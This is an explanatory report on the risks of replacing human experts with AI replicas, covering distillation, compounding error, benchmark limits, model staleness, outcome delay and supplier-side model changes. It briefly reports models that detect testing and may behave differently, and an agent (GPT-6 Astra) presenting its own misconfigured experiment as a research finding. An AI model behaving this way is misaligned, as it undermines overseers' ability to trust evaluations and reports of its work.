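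Model teachers can also give misleading feedback on a student's work. Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Traps and Guards*, had student models attempt questions many times, then compared how the distillation objective scored correct and wrong attempts. The wrong attempt scored better on 22% to 66% of questions, depending on the task and the models. Larger teachers did not solve the problem, and on one difficult set of questions the share rose from 60% with an 8-billion-parameter teacher to 66% with a 32-billion-parameter one.

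### Repairing a distilled model

An organisation that buys a distilled model may want to correct it without access to the original training data. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, tried to do this using pairs of good and bad answers. Their method makes the good answers more likely while limiting changes to the model's other outputs, as measured on a substitute set of texts. Scores for truthfulness and ethical judgment improved by about 2% to 9%, and the models' ability to predict ordinary text worsened by less than 2%. The gains were modest, and the largest model had only 1.2 billion parameters. The method can't fix a loss that nobody has noticed, because someone must know which behaviour needs repair and supply examples of it.

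### Errors that lead to more errors

Some replicas make a series of decisions, each of which affects the input to the next. A replica of a telephone nurse, for example, chooses each question based on the previous answers. If it asks a poor question early on, the conversation may go in a direction that never appeared in the nurses' records, where the replica is more likely to make further mistakes. Researchers call this compounding error.

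The classic result comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*. Suppose a student makes a mistake on a fraction ε of steps when it is in situations that the expert would have reached. Over T steps, its expected total cost J satisfies

J(student) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

A replica could first go wrong at any of T steps, each with a probability of about ε, and a mistake can spoil up to T steps. Multiplying the three gives T²ε. Suppose a replica has a 1% chance of error at each step and never recovers after the first one. It will spend an average of about 0.53 steps off course in a ten-step conversation and 1.97 in a twenty-step one, so doubling the length makes the number of steps off course almost four times as large. If each error affected only its own step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

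This is a worst case, and Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the growth with the square of the number of steps is avoidable under certain conditions. They ask how far the student falls short of the expert after training on n recorded conversations. The older analysis gives a shortfall of order R·T·log|Π|/n, where R is the most that a whole conversation can be worth and |Π| is the number of possible policies the student could learn. If every step is worth one point, R equals T and the shortfall grows with T². Foster and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

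shortfall ≤ 8R·log(2|Π|/δ)/n

The bound no longer has a separate factor of T. If every step counts, the shortfall now grows only in proportion to T. If only the final result counts, such as whether the caller gets the right appointment, the shortfall need not grow with the length of the conversation. The proof limits the share of conversations in which the student departs from the expert at least once. Such a conversation can lose at most R, however many steps go wrong.

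The result depends on four conditions:

- Training uses the logarithmic loss described above, which takes account of the probability the student gives to each of the expert's actions.
- The student is capable of representing the expert's way of deciding exactly.
- The student uses the same parameters at every step, so a longer task does not give it more to learn.
- The expert always makes the same decision in the same situation.

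Language models normally meet the conditions on the loss and the parameters, but the other two conditions are doubtful when the teacher is a person. People decide inconsistently. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert is inconsistent and every step counts, the number of recorded conversations needed can again grow with T², unless mistakes are easy to recover from. If the expert uses information outside the record, no student can represent the expert's decisions exactly.

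Experiments agree with this theory. Foster and colleagues found that performance did not worsen with length in a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where the conditions roughly held. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studies students that see only part of the situation. In simulated movement tasks of 50 to 450 steps, students trained only on the expert's recordings fell further behind as the tasks became longer. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows mathematically that when students can't represent the expert, errors can grow with length even under the logarithmic loss. Better algorithms can reduce this growth, but efficient ones can reduce it only to a limited extent.

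The usual remedy is to train the student on its own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a method for this called DAgger. The student acts, the expert labels each situation the student reaches with the right action, and the developer adds these examples to the data and retrains. The extra loss is then roughly u·T·ε, where ε is now the error rate in situations the student reaches and u is the most loss that one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert could quickly put things right, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to T.

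*Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026) tests recovery by starting agents partway through tasks that had already gone wrong. Agents trained on a student's mistakes and a teacher's corrections recovered most often. Agents trained on the teacher's successful work did better than self-trained agents on tasks started from the beginning, but were no better at recovering. A standard test that starts every task from the beginning would miss this weakness.

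Compounding error doesn't explain every failure. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher took over from the student late in tasks, at the points where they disagreed most. It did better than the student from the same positions in every environment. The situations were often still recoverable, and the teacher could have demonstrated how to recover. In a clinic, the nurses would have to provide those demonstrations, so the clinic should collect them before the nurses leave.

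## Why do good test results fail to carry over to real use?

People usually test a replica before it takes over from experts, and it often does well on cases that someone has chosen, written up and answered in advance. In real use, cases arrive unsorted, callers describe them badly, and the right answer may never be known. Rao and colleagues note in their NIST report that most tests before release take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of what happens in use. They also cite models that detected when they were being tested, and such models may behave differently in real use.

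### Two tests of professional work

In October 2025, two large tests of AI on professional work gave very different results. The first, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), had professionals turn their own work into tasks, such as preparing a quote or a report. Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked unlabelled work by people and models. They judged the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as the human's or better on 47.6% of tasks.

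*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on whole projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Each agent received the client's brief and files, and three evaluators decided whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of projects.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
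|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 tasks, of which experts graded 220 | 240 projects |
| Kind of work | 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 23 categories, mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
| Average time for a person | About 7 hours | About 29 hours |
| Best score, October 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5's score | 39% | 1.7% |

The difference comes mainly from the kind of work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) points out that GDPval mostly requires text and office documents, which models handle well, while the Remote Labor Index mostly requires multimedia, which they handled badly. Some agents delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, or floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches. Evaluators found 36% of the deliverables incomplete and 18% corrupted.

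The way the researchers ran the agents explains less. The agents at first had one hour per project and little professional software, but after the researchers gave them more of both, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. Project length is also a doubtful explanation. Models did worse on longer GDPval tasks, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they were no less successful on freelance projects that take people longer. The models could not transcribe music, which a professional can do quickly, but they finished in minutes some work that takes people hours.

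Scores on both tests have since risen steeply. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% on GDPval (60% wins and 14% ties). On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, against about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic figures cited by the analyst Hinchcliffe (2026) in *The Looming Labor Cliff*. Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. For the mid-2026 results, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent to criticise its drafts. An operator who runs the same model with less time and fewer tools should expect a lower score.

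### Tidier inputs

The person who writes a test case does part of the expert's job by deciding which facts matter. For example, a clinic might test its software on nurses' notes from old calls, which contain the symptoms the nurses thought to ask about. Even if the software sorts 90% of the notes correctly, the clinic doesn't know whether the software can get the same facts from a frightened caller.

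GDPval and the Remote Labor Index give the model everything it needs at the start, and the model can't ask the client questions. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much detailed instructions help by cutting them to 42% of their original length on average. The shorter versions left out details such as where to find a figure in the files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on them, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

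The research organisation Epoch AI tried models on its own staff's work, where gathering context is part of the task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements for an employee's work. They did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that needed judgment. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was studying. A test that supplied a correctly configured experiment would have missed this weakness.

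### A different mix of cases

A model's average score depends partly on the mix of cases it handles. Suppose the clinic's software is right on 96% of calls about a single complaint and 76% of calls from people with several illnesses. If 90% of the test calls are about a single complaint, it scores 94% on the test. If only 60% of real calls are, its accuracy in use is 88%, even though the software is the same.

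GPT-5's scores of 39% and 1.7% are an extreme example of the same effect. Test designers also tend to leave out work that is hard to test. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that involve dealing with the client or working in a team. GDPval leaves out tasks that need extensive unwritten knowledge, an organisation's own software, or communication between people. Such tasks make up nearly all the work of a refund desk or a telephone clinic.

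Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* finds that 29 AI tests together cover 924 of the 18,797 work tasks in a US government list, or about 5%. The tests cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. Mercor builds such tests and so has an interest in finding gaps, but the unevenness is hard to dismiss. When a test's mix of cases differs from an operator's own work, the operator can partly correct for this by scoring each type of case separately and weighting the results by how often each type occurs in that work, but it can't do this for types the test omits.

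### Users who leave out or misread information

How well a replica works with the public depends on what people tell it and what they do with its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, revising each one until they all agreed on the best of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each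 participant worked through up to two scenarios as the patient, chose a course of action, and named the conditions they had considered. Each group produced 600 responses. An answer on conditions counted as correct if it included at least one from the doctors' list.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, 60 times per scenario.

| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
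|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group, who searched for themselves, had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people given a model, even though the model could name one 95% of the time. The two groups did about equally well at choosing an action.

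On average, about 26 percentage points of the fall came from conversations in which the model never mentioned a relevant condition. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned further symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

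At least another 34 points were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

Two common substitutes for human testing, exam questions and simulated patients, would not have predicted this. The researchers tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right action in 57.3%, both well above the rates for real participants. How often they named a relevant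 condition in a scenario had no relationship to how hard real people found that scenario.

Participants used the three models between August and October 2024, so the figures do not describe current models. Bean and colleagues are unsure whether newer ones would do better with real users or only do better alone, which would widen the gap. A model that asks good follow-up questions might recover much of the first loss. The study also used written scenarios rather than sick people and compared the models with internet searches rather than with nurses. It is strong evidence that a score on written cases can mislead, but weaker evidence about how a replica compares with the staff it replaces.

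### Scoring by agreement instead of outcome

Most tests of professional work measure whether experts approve of an answer, because finding out what happened afterwards takes too long. In GDPval, two experts who compared the same work agreed 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to rate tasks that GPT-5 had lost, and 23% of the new ratings favored GPT-5.

Graders' approval also depends on how the work looks. Claude Opus 4.1, the overall winner, stood out for formatting and layout, while GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations. A firm that chose between them by win rate could end up with the less accurate model because its work was better presented. The comparison was also not perfectly blind, since some models have a recognisable style and Grok's output sometimes included its name.

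Evaluators on the Remote Labor Index agreed far more often, 94.4% of the time. But almost all the work they saw was unacceptable, so they agreed on most of it by rejecting it. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the AI work becomes more complex. Better work also takes more effort to check. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 supplied a convincing AI-generated picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and untextured. An evaluator had to open the model file to notice this.

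An AI judge makes this problem worse. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it until it passed about 3% of earlier models' work, as human evaluators had. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the 6.3% that people accepted, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An organisation could therefore use such a judge to choose between two replicas, but not to decide whether either is good enough. A judge that agreed with staff about last year's replica might pass two or three times as much of this year's work as staff would.

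### Test items seen in training

If a model met a test question during training, it may have learned the answer without learning how to solve similar questions. Its score then overstates how well it will do on new cases. Developers may also train a model on material that closely resembles a well-known test, which Hong and colleagues compare to teaching to the exam. Developers of a replica can cause the same problem by splitting old records at random into training and test data. If a patient rang twice about the same pain, one call may land in the training data and the other in the test.

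To prevent this, Bean and colleagues wrote new scenarios, and Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private and block websites where some of the finished work appears. But GDPval's 220 graded tasks are public, and models can search the web while working on them. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the public tasks are set at a date that has now passed. One requires an analysis of the energy market for the first half of 2025, and a model can now look up what happened. Even if hindsight turned all of those tasks from failures into successes, the score would rise by only about five points, so hindsight can't explain the rise from 47.6% to 74%.

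A clinic can guard against both problems by testing its software only on calls made after the model's training data ends, and by blocking its access to anything recorded after each call.

### Where current models match or beat professionals

The best models now match or beat experienced professionals most of the time on self-contained research, writing and office tasks. GPT-5.2 Pro already did so, and developers have released much stronger models since. The best model now produces work a client would accept on about two in five freelance projects. Even the weak agents of 2025 equalled freelancers on some sound editing, advertising images, report writing and interactive charts. Epoch AI removed one charting task from its own test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work.

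Comparing models with students sets a lower bar than comparing them with experts. *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects* (Hughes and Alexander, 2026) used an AI grader to mark complete projects, including the code, charts and written paper. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85% and GPT-5.2 scored 82%, while good undergraduates typically score 80%. Claude Opus 4.6 earned 98% of the marks for writing checks on the data but only 70% of the marks for the abstract, where it had to decide what mattered.

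*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on whole jobs, using Epoch AI's tasks, and found that none met the standard for employees. That gap may close, because *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found, from more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers, that AI mostly improves gradually across many text-based tasks at once. An organisation that finds a model slightly worse than its experts should therefore test again within months.

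Even when a model has a high win rate, someone still has to find the cases where it loses. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that GPT-5 alone worked about 90 times as fast as an expert. When an expert reviewed each piece of work and redid the unsatisfactory ones, the work went only 1.12 times as fast as when the expert did everything. Better models will improve the second figure, but most of the time saved came from skipping the review, which is how anyone would notice bad work.

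### What a test needs before it can support replacing experts

Tests should use real inputs. For the clinic, that means a random sample of recent calls with all their gaps and background noise, plus live conversations with members of the public if the software will ask the questions itself. A public benchmark can help narrow the choice of models, but it can't replace this step, and its quality needs checking too. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI reached a verdict on four benchmarks and judged three flawed.

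A test needs to score the experts on the same items and by the same reference standard as the software, because the software's score alone can't show whether it is an improvement. GDPval comes closer to this than most tests because it compares each model's work with a professional's. But it uses the professional's work only as the basis for comparison, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and cost ignore the possibility that the professional's work was also unsatisfactory.

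Rare cases in which a mistake could do serious harm need their own test results. When experts rated how serious GPT-5's losses on GDPval were, about half of the ratings described work that was usable but weaker than the human's. Around 3% described work that would be catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. A win rate counts both kinds of loss equally. A random sample also contains too few rare cases to measure performance on them precisely. If 3% of calls are of a dangerous and unusual kind, a sample of 1,000 contains about 30 of them, and one more mistake changes the software's score on those calls by over three percentage points. The clinic would have to add several hundred more of these calls from its records and report the results separately from the average.

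## How do staleness, delay and unannounced changes hide a decline?

A test measures how well a replica performs on the day of the test. In the months that follow, medicine, products and customers change, and the replica may not change with them. Its supplier may also alter it without telling anyone. Either problem can make the replica's decisions worse long before there is evidence of the decline.

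### Staleness

*Staleness* is the mismatch that grows when the world or expert practice changes after training but the model does not. Suppose that a year after the clinic replaced its nurses, regulators warn that a popular new drug can inflame the pancreas. Nurses would read the warning and start asking callers with stomach pain whether they take the drug. Software trained before the warning would keep putting many of those callers in the routine queue.

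Retesting the software might not reveal the problem, because the test set gets old too. The answers in the clinic's file of old calls reflect what doctors knew at the time, so the software still scores 90% on it. A version that had learned about the drug could score lower, because it would mark some calls as urgent that the file lists as routine.

Experts don't always adapt faster, though. Some nurses will miss the warning, while an operator can add a line to a language model's instructions and change how it handles every call from that afternoon on.

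Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how models age. They used 32 sets of dated records: two on the weather in Basel, four on waiting times at hospital clinics, 15 on flight delays at US airports and 11 on share prices. They combined each set with four common types of model, which made 128 combinations. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data ending on a random date, then tested it on data from a later date. Their measure was

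relative error = error at the later date ÷ error at the time of training

where "error" is the average squared difference between prediction and result. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled.

Models got worse with age in 91% of the combinations. This rate may not hold for AI models in general, because airports and share prices supplied 26 of the 32 datasets and so dominate the count. All the models forecast numbers, such as the length of a delay, and none was a language model or imitated an expert. The 91% also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lost, and the paper does not state how large a decline had to be to qualify. Each model was compared with its own past performance, so a model could age badly and still be better than the people it replaced.

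How the models declined matters more to an operator than the 91% figure. One neural network was accurate for about a year before its errors rose sharply, while a simple linear model stayed accurate on the same data. A clinic that checked the neural network for six months and then stopped would have missed the decline. In other cases the typical error hardly changed but the errors became much more variable, so the average error would have hidden the decline. These declines occurred even though Vela and colleagues had deliberately excluded data with abrupt changes. They found other models that coped well with obvious *drift*, a change over time in the cases a model receives or in the right answers to them. Drift in the incoming cases is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular model has got worse.

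Medical models also decline in different ways. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in which models that predicted deaths stayed useful for more than a year, then slowly declined. In another study, models of acute kidney injury could still rank patients by risk after nine years, but the risks they predicted no longer closely matched how often the injury occurred. A hospital that treated every patient with a predicted risk above 10%, for example, could have treated too many patients or too few.

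The evidence on language models is harder to interpret. A review by Guan and colleagues cites a study that gave GPT-4 the same radiology exam twice, several months apart, and found that it chose a different answer to 25.5% of the questions. The differences must have come from random variation or from changes OpenAI had made, not from staleness, because an unaltered model does not change its answers as it gets older. Some of the new answers may have been corrections. Other studies in the review found that GPT-4 got worse over time at radiology questions and at following instructions, but OpenAI was updating the model in those cases too.

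A language model that stays the same can go out of date. Its answers may rely on old diagnostic criteria or leave out a new disease, and still sound confident. The usual remedy is to let the model search current documents before it answers. This should work well for the drug warning, which regulators publish. It works less well when practice changes without anyone writing it down, such as when nurses notice that callers from one care home tend to play down their symptoms.

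### Updating without fresh decisions

The other remedy is retraining. According to Vela and colleagues, regular retraining requires a signal that the model needs it, a reliable way to do it, and constant access to recent correct answers. Replacing the experts makes those answers much harder to get.

While the nurses took calls, the clinic collected 1,000 expert decisions a month at no extra cost. After the switch, its records contain the software's decisions instead. If the developer retrains the software on those, the software will learn to repeat its own mistakes. The clinic could pay nurses to judge recordings of 50 calls a month, but collecting 1,000 decisions would then take 20 months, and practice may have changed again by then. Vela and colleagues describe the same trade-off between having recent training data and having enough of it. The nurses may also lose their skill if judging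 these recordings is the only triage they still do.

The clinic could retrain on outcomes, which would avoid copying anybody's errors. But outcomes arrive late, and for some decisions they never arrive.

Retraining can also do harm. Guan and colleagues warn of catastrophic forgetting, in which a model trained on new cases gets worse at older ones, including rare conditions. Vela and colleagues note that healthcare and other high-risk industries have often avoided automatic retraining for such reasons, so their models age.

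### Outcome delay

*Outcome delay* is the time between a decision and the evidence of whether it was right. Suppose a replica makes 1,000 decisions a week, and the operator learns whether each one was right 26 weeks later. One day the replica's error rate rises from 2% to 4%.

The replica now makes 40 errors a week instead of 20. For the next 26 weeks, every outcome that arrives belongs to a decision from before the change, so the reported error rate stays at 2%. By the time the first informative outcome arrives, the replica has made

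(40 − 20) × 26 = 520

extra errors. No analysis of outcomes, however clever, could have revealed the change sooner.

If the operator learns every outcome, it will see about 40 errors in the first new week instead of the expected 20, which is very unlikely to be chance. If it learns only one outcome in ten, it will see about four errors instead of the expected two. It would see four or more about one week in seven even if the replica had not changed, so it would have to wait longer to be sure.

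A gradual decline takes even longer to detect. If the error rate climbs steadily from 2% to 4% over the first 26 weeks and stays there, the first outcomes to arrive afterwards look normal. The full doubling appears in the figures only after a year, by which time the replica has made about 780 extra errors.

The delay also hides improvements. After the operator fixes the fault, bad outcomes from old decisions keep arriving for another 26 weeks, so the fix appears not to have worked. If the developer updates the replica every two months, each outcome comes from a version that is no longer in use.

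### Ford's veteran engineers

The US carmaker Ford has faced much longer delays, because a flaw in a car's design may not cause a failure until years after engineers approve it. Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, reports that recalls were costing the company $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Over roughly three years, Ford brought in about 350 veteran engineers to train younger staff, reprogram AI tools that weren't working well, and look for flaws in designs before production. Charles Poon, the vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, told reporters that Ford had been mistaken to think that giving AI its design requirements would be enough to produce high quality.

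Ford's own statements and the reports of its press briefing support a weaker claim than the one many outlets made, that Ford replaced engineers with AI and then hired them back (for example, Bradley (2026), *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back*). According to Rogelberg, the 350 included people from Ford's suppliers as well as former employees. A company statement quoted by Rosenholtz, in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, adds that some were internal promotions. In its own history of the turnaround, Ford (2026) reports roughly 300 hires and does not mention a failure of AI as the reason.

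Ford's executives admitted relying too much on automation. Sellers (2026), in *Ford's 'gray beard' rehire is a warning shot for AI-first workforces*, quotes the chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, as saying that Ford had been "relying more and more on automated quality systems", with disappointing results. Sellers also writes that the most experienced engineers had left before Ford could fully capture what they knew. But none of the executives quoted said that Ford had dismissed these engineers and given their decisions to AI, so the case shows a related problem but is not good evidence about replicas.

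AI can't explain the whole cost of the recalls either. In Noble's *Detroit News* article, *Ford had a record-breaking recall year*, Galhotra says that when Ford began tackling its quality problems, they came about equally from design, manufacturing and suppliers. Noble also reports that Ford issued 152 recalls in 2025, nearly twice the previous record for any carmaker. About 40 of them repeated earlier software recalls, after an audit found that Ford had no robust way to make sure the software had been installed. Ford had also doubled its safety team, and a larger team finds more faults.

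The case is better evidence about delay. In June 2026, a few months after that record year, Ford came first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new owners. Both results can be accurate, since many of the recalled cars were older models. Rogelberg reports that Galhotra calls recall costs a lagging metric and could not say when the numbers would fall. Anyone who judged the veteran engineers by the 2025 recalls would have concluded that hiring them had failed.

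Ford has several sources of evidence about quality, and they arrive at very different times.

| Evidence | When it arrives |
|---|---|
| Taking apart a newly built engine | Before the engines ship |
| J.D. Power's initial quality survey | After 90 days of ownership |
| J.D. Power's dependability survey | After three years of ownership |
| Recalls and warranty claims | Up to many years later |

Ford has tried to rely more on early signs of faults. In *I'm the VP of Vehicle Hardware Engineering. For Me, Quality is Personal* (2026), Poon explains that one engine plant now takes engines apart every day and holds back shipments if it finds a fault. Staff also test the oil for traces of metal, which can show that a part is wearing out while the engine still runs perfectly. AI helps by comparing hundreds of complicated test readings and picking out slight anomalies that a person would struggle to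 see.

A clinic can look for early signs in the same way. It may need months to learn of every missed illness, but it could check within days whether callers in the routine queue rang back or went to an emergency department. Some people ring back for other reasons, so these signs are imperfect, but they would shorten the wait considerably.

### Speed and savings

Callers know immediately how long they waited, but they may not learn for weeks whether the advice was right. Suppose the new software removes a ten-minute wait but raises the error rate from 2% to 4%. If 1,000 callers answer a survey as soon as their calls end, and the shorter wait pleases 200 more of them than before, satisfaction rises by 20 percentage points. The survey misses the 20 additional callers who received wrong advice, because none of them knows it yet. The shorter wait is still a real benefit, and for someone having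 a heart attack it could be the most important one.

Efforts to increase speed can also reduce quality directly. Guan and colleagues warn that optimising a medical model for speed or efficiency can make it worse in other ways. On March 26, 2026, the AI company Anthropic changed its programming assistant, Claude Code, to reduce the wait when users returned to a session after more than an hour. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the software was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it went on deleting the reasoning at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive.

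Operators and suppliers can save time and money by sending some cases to a smaller model. This works well if the smaller model gets only cases it can handle. But suppose a large model is wrong on 2% of cases and a small one on 6%. If the operator sends a random half of cases to the small model when the service is busy, the overall error rate is then 4%. Neither model has changed, and a test of the large model would still show 2%. A company can also save money by checking less often, as the automated investment adviser Betterment did with its customers' accounts.

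### Changes by the supplier

Many organisations build their replicas on a model that another company runs. They send it each case and get an answer back, but they can't see what happens in between.

In August and early September 2025, many users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the three separate faults that Anthropic found. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, another put strange characters or broken code in some answers, and the third made the system choose poorer options too often when selecting its output.

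The first fault began on August 5 and lasted about a month. It affected few requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, but a change on August 29 made it much more common. It affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by running a weaker model at busy times. Willison quotes the company's denial that it ever reduces quality because of demand.

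Anthropic's report on the faults, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, explains why the company's tests missed them. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so it could still finish a test task correctly. Test scores vary by chance, which made small declines hard to see. The faults had different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Anthropic said it would develop more sensitive tests and run them continuously on the systems that customers use.

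An average can hide such a fault, just as it can hide errors on rare cases. If the fault raises a replica's error rate from 2% to 10% on 1% of requests, the overall rate rises only to 2.08%. But the errors may fall mostly on a few users. Anthropic said that once its system had sent a user to a wrong server, it tended to send that user's later requests there too. One clinic could therefore have had a serious problem while the supplier's average barely changed.

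The faults in Claude Code in 2026 were in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, including the one of March 26, and reports that none of them affected the API, through which other companies' software uses the model. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so their complaints varied widely. An operator that tested only the model would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to test the whole product, with the settings and long sessions its staff used.

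Some suppliers let customers stay on a version of a model fixed on a particular date. This prevents planned updates from changing the replica unexpectedly, but it doesn't protect against server faults, and the version goes stale.

### Testing for a swapped model

An operator can check for itself whether a supplier has changed a model. Comparing one old answer with one new answer isn't enough, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare samples of answers instead. The steps are:

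1. Choose a set of prompts and collect several answers to each from a trusted copy of the model.
2. Send the same prompts to the supplier and collect several answers to each.
3. Measure how similar the answers are within each sample and between the two.
4. Mix the two samples together, divide them at random, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
5. Conclude that the models differ if the real difference is larger than nearly all the random ones.

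The measure in the third step is called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within the trusted sample) + (average similarity within the supplier's sample) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

MMD² is zero when both sets of answers come from the same distribution. Suppose two answers have a similarity of 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are not. For one borderline call, the trusted copy answers "urgent" 80% of the time and the supplier's model 50% of the time. Two answers from the trusted copy match 68% of the time, two from the supplier's model 50%, and one from each 50%. MMD² is therefore 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. For longer answers, Gao and colleagues used a simple similarity measure that compares two texts position by position.

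This test used an average of only ten answers per prompt and had a median power of 77.4% against a range of altered models, so it would typically detect a real change about three times in four. The researchers then tested 31 commercial services that offered four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's released versions.

A difference may mean that the supplier compressed the model to save money or that it improved the model, and only scoring the answers can show whether quality fell. The test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Anyone can download Llama, but an operator that uses a private model such as Claude must instead save a large set of answers when it first approves the model, then compare later answers with those.

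*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that tests based only on the text of answers are poor at detecting subtle changes, such as when a supplier stores the same model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run. Such tests are also weak when a supplier sends only some requests, chosen at random, to a cheaper model. Under the formula above, if the supplier swaps the model for a tenth of requests, MMD² falls to a hundredth of its value, from 0.18 to 0.0018 in the example, and the operator needs roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the change. A supplier that recognises the test prompts can defeat the test altogether by using the right model for those and a cheaper one for everything else.

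An operator can run a stronger test if it can see the probability the model gives to each word, but many suppliers don't provide these probabilities. Cai and colleagues also discuss secure hardware that can prove which model produced an answer, but this would require the supplier's cooperation. An operator without either can make its test prompts look like ordinary cases and spread them through the day. The clinic could send in recent calls whose right answers it already knows, which would also show whether a changed model had become better or worse.

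## How can a replica be compared fairly with the experts?

Regular testing can show that a clinic's software has changed, but not whether it is as good as the nurses were. For that, the clinic must compare the two directly. It can choose from four main designs, and the stronger ones cost more or put more callers at risk.

### Four designs

The easiest and weakest design is to score past cases. The clinic gives the software several thousand old calls for which it knows both the nurse's decision and the later diagnosis, then counts the errors each made. This takes a few days and endangers nobody. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) notes that a model, unlike a person, can be rerun on a case from last year. However, the calls are old, the software gets only what the nurse asked about and wrote down, and the nurse's decision may have affected what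 the clinic later learned about the caller.

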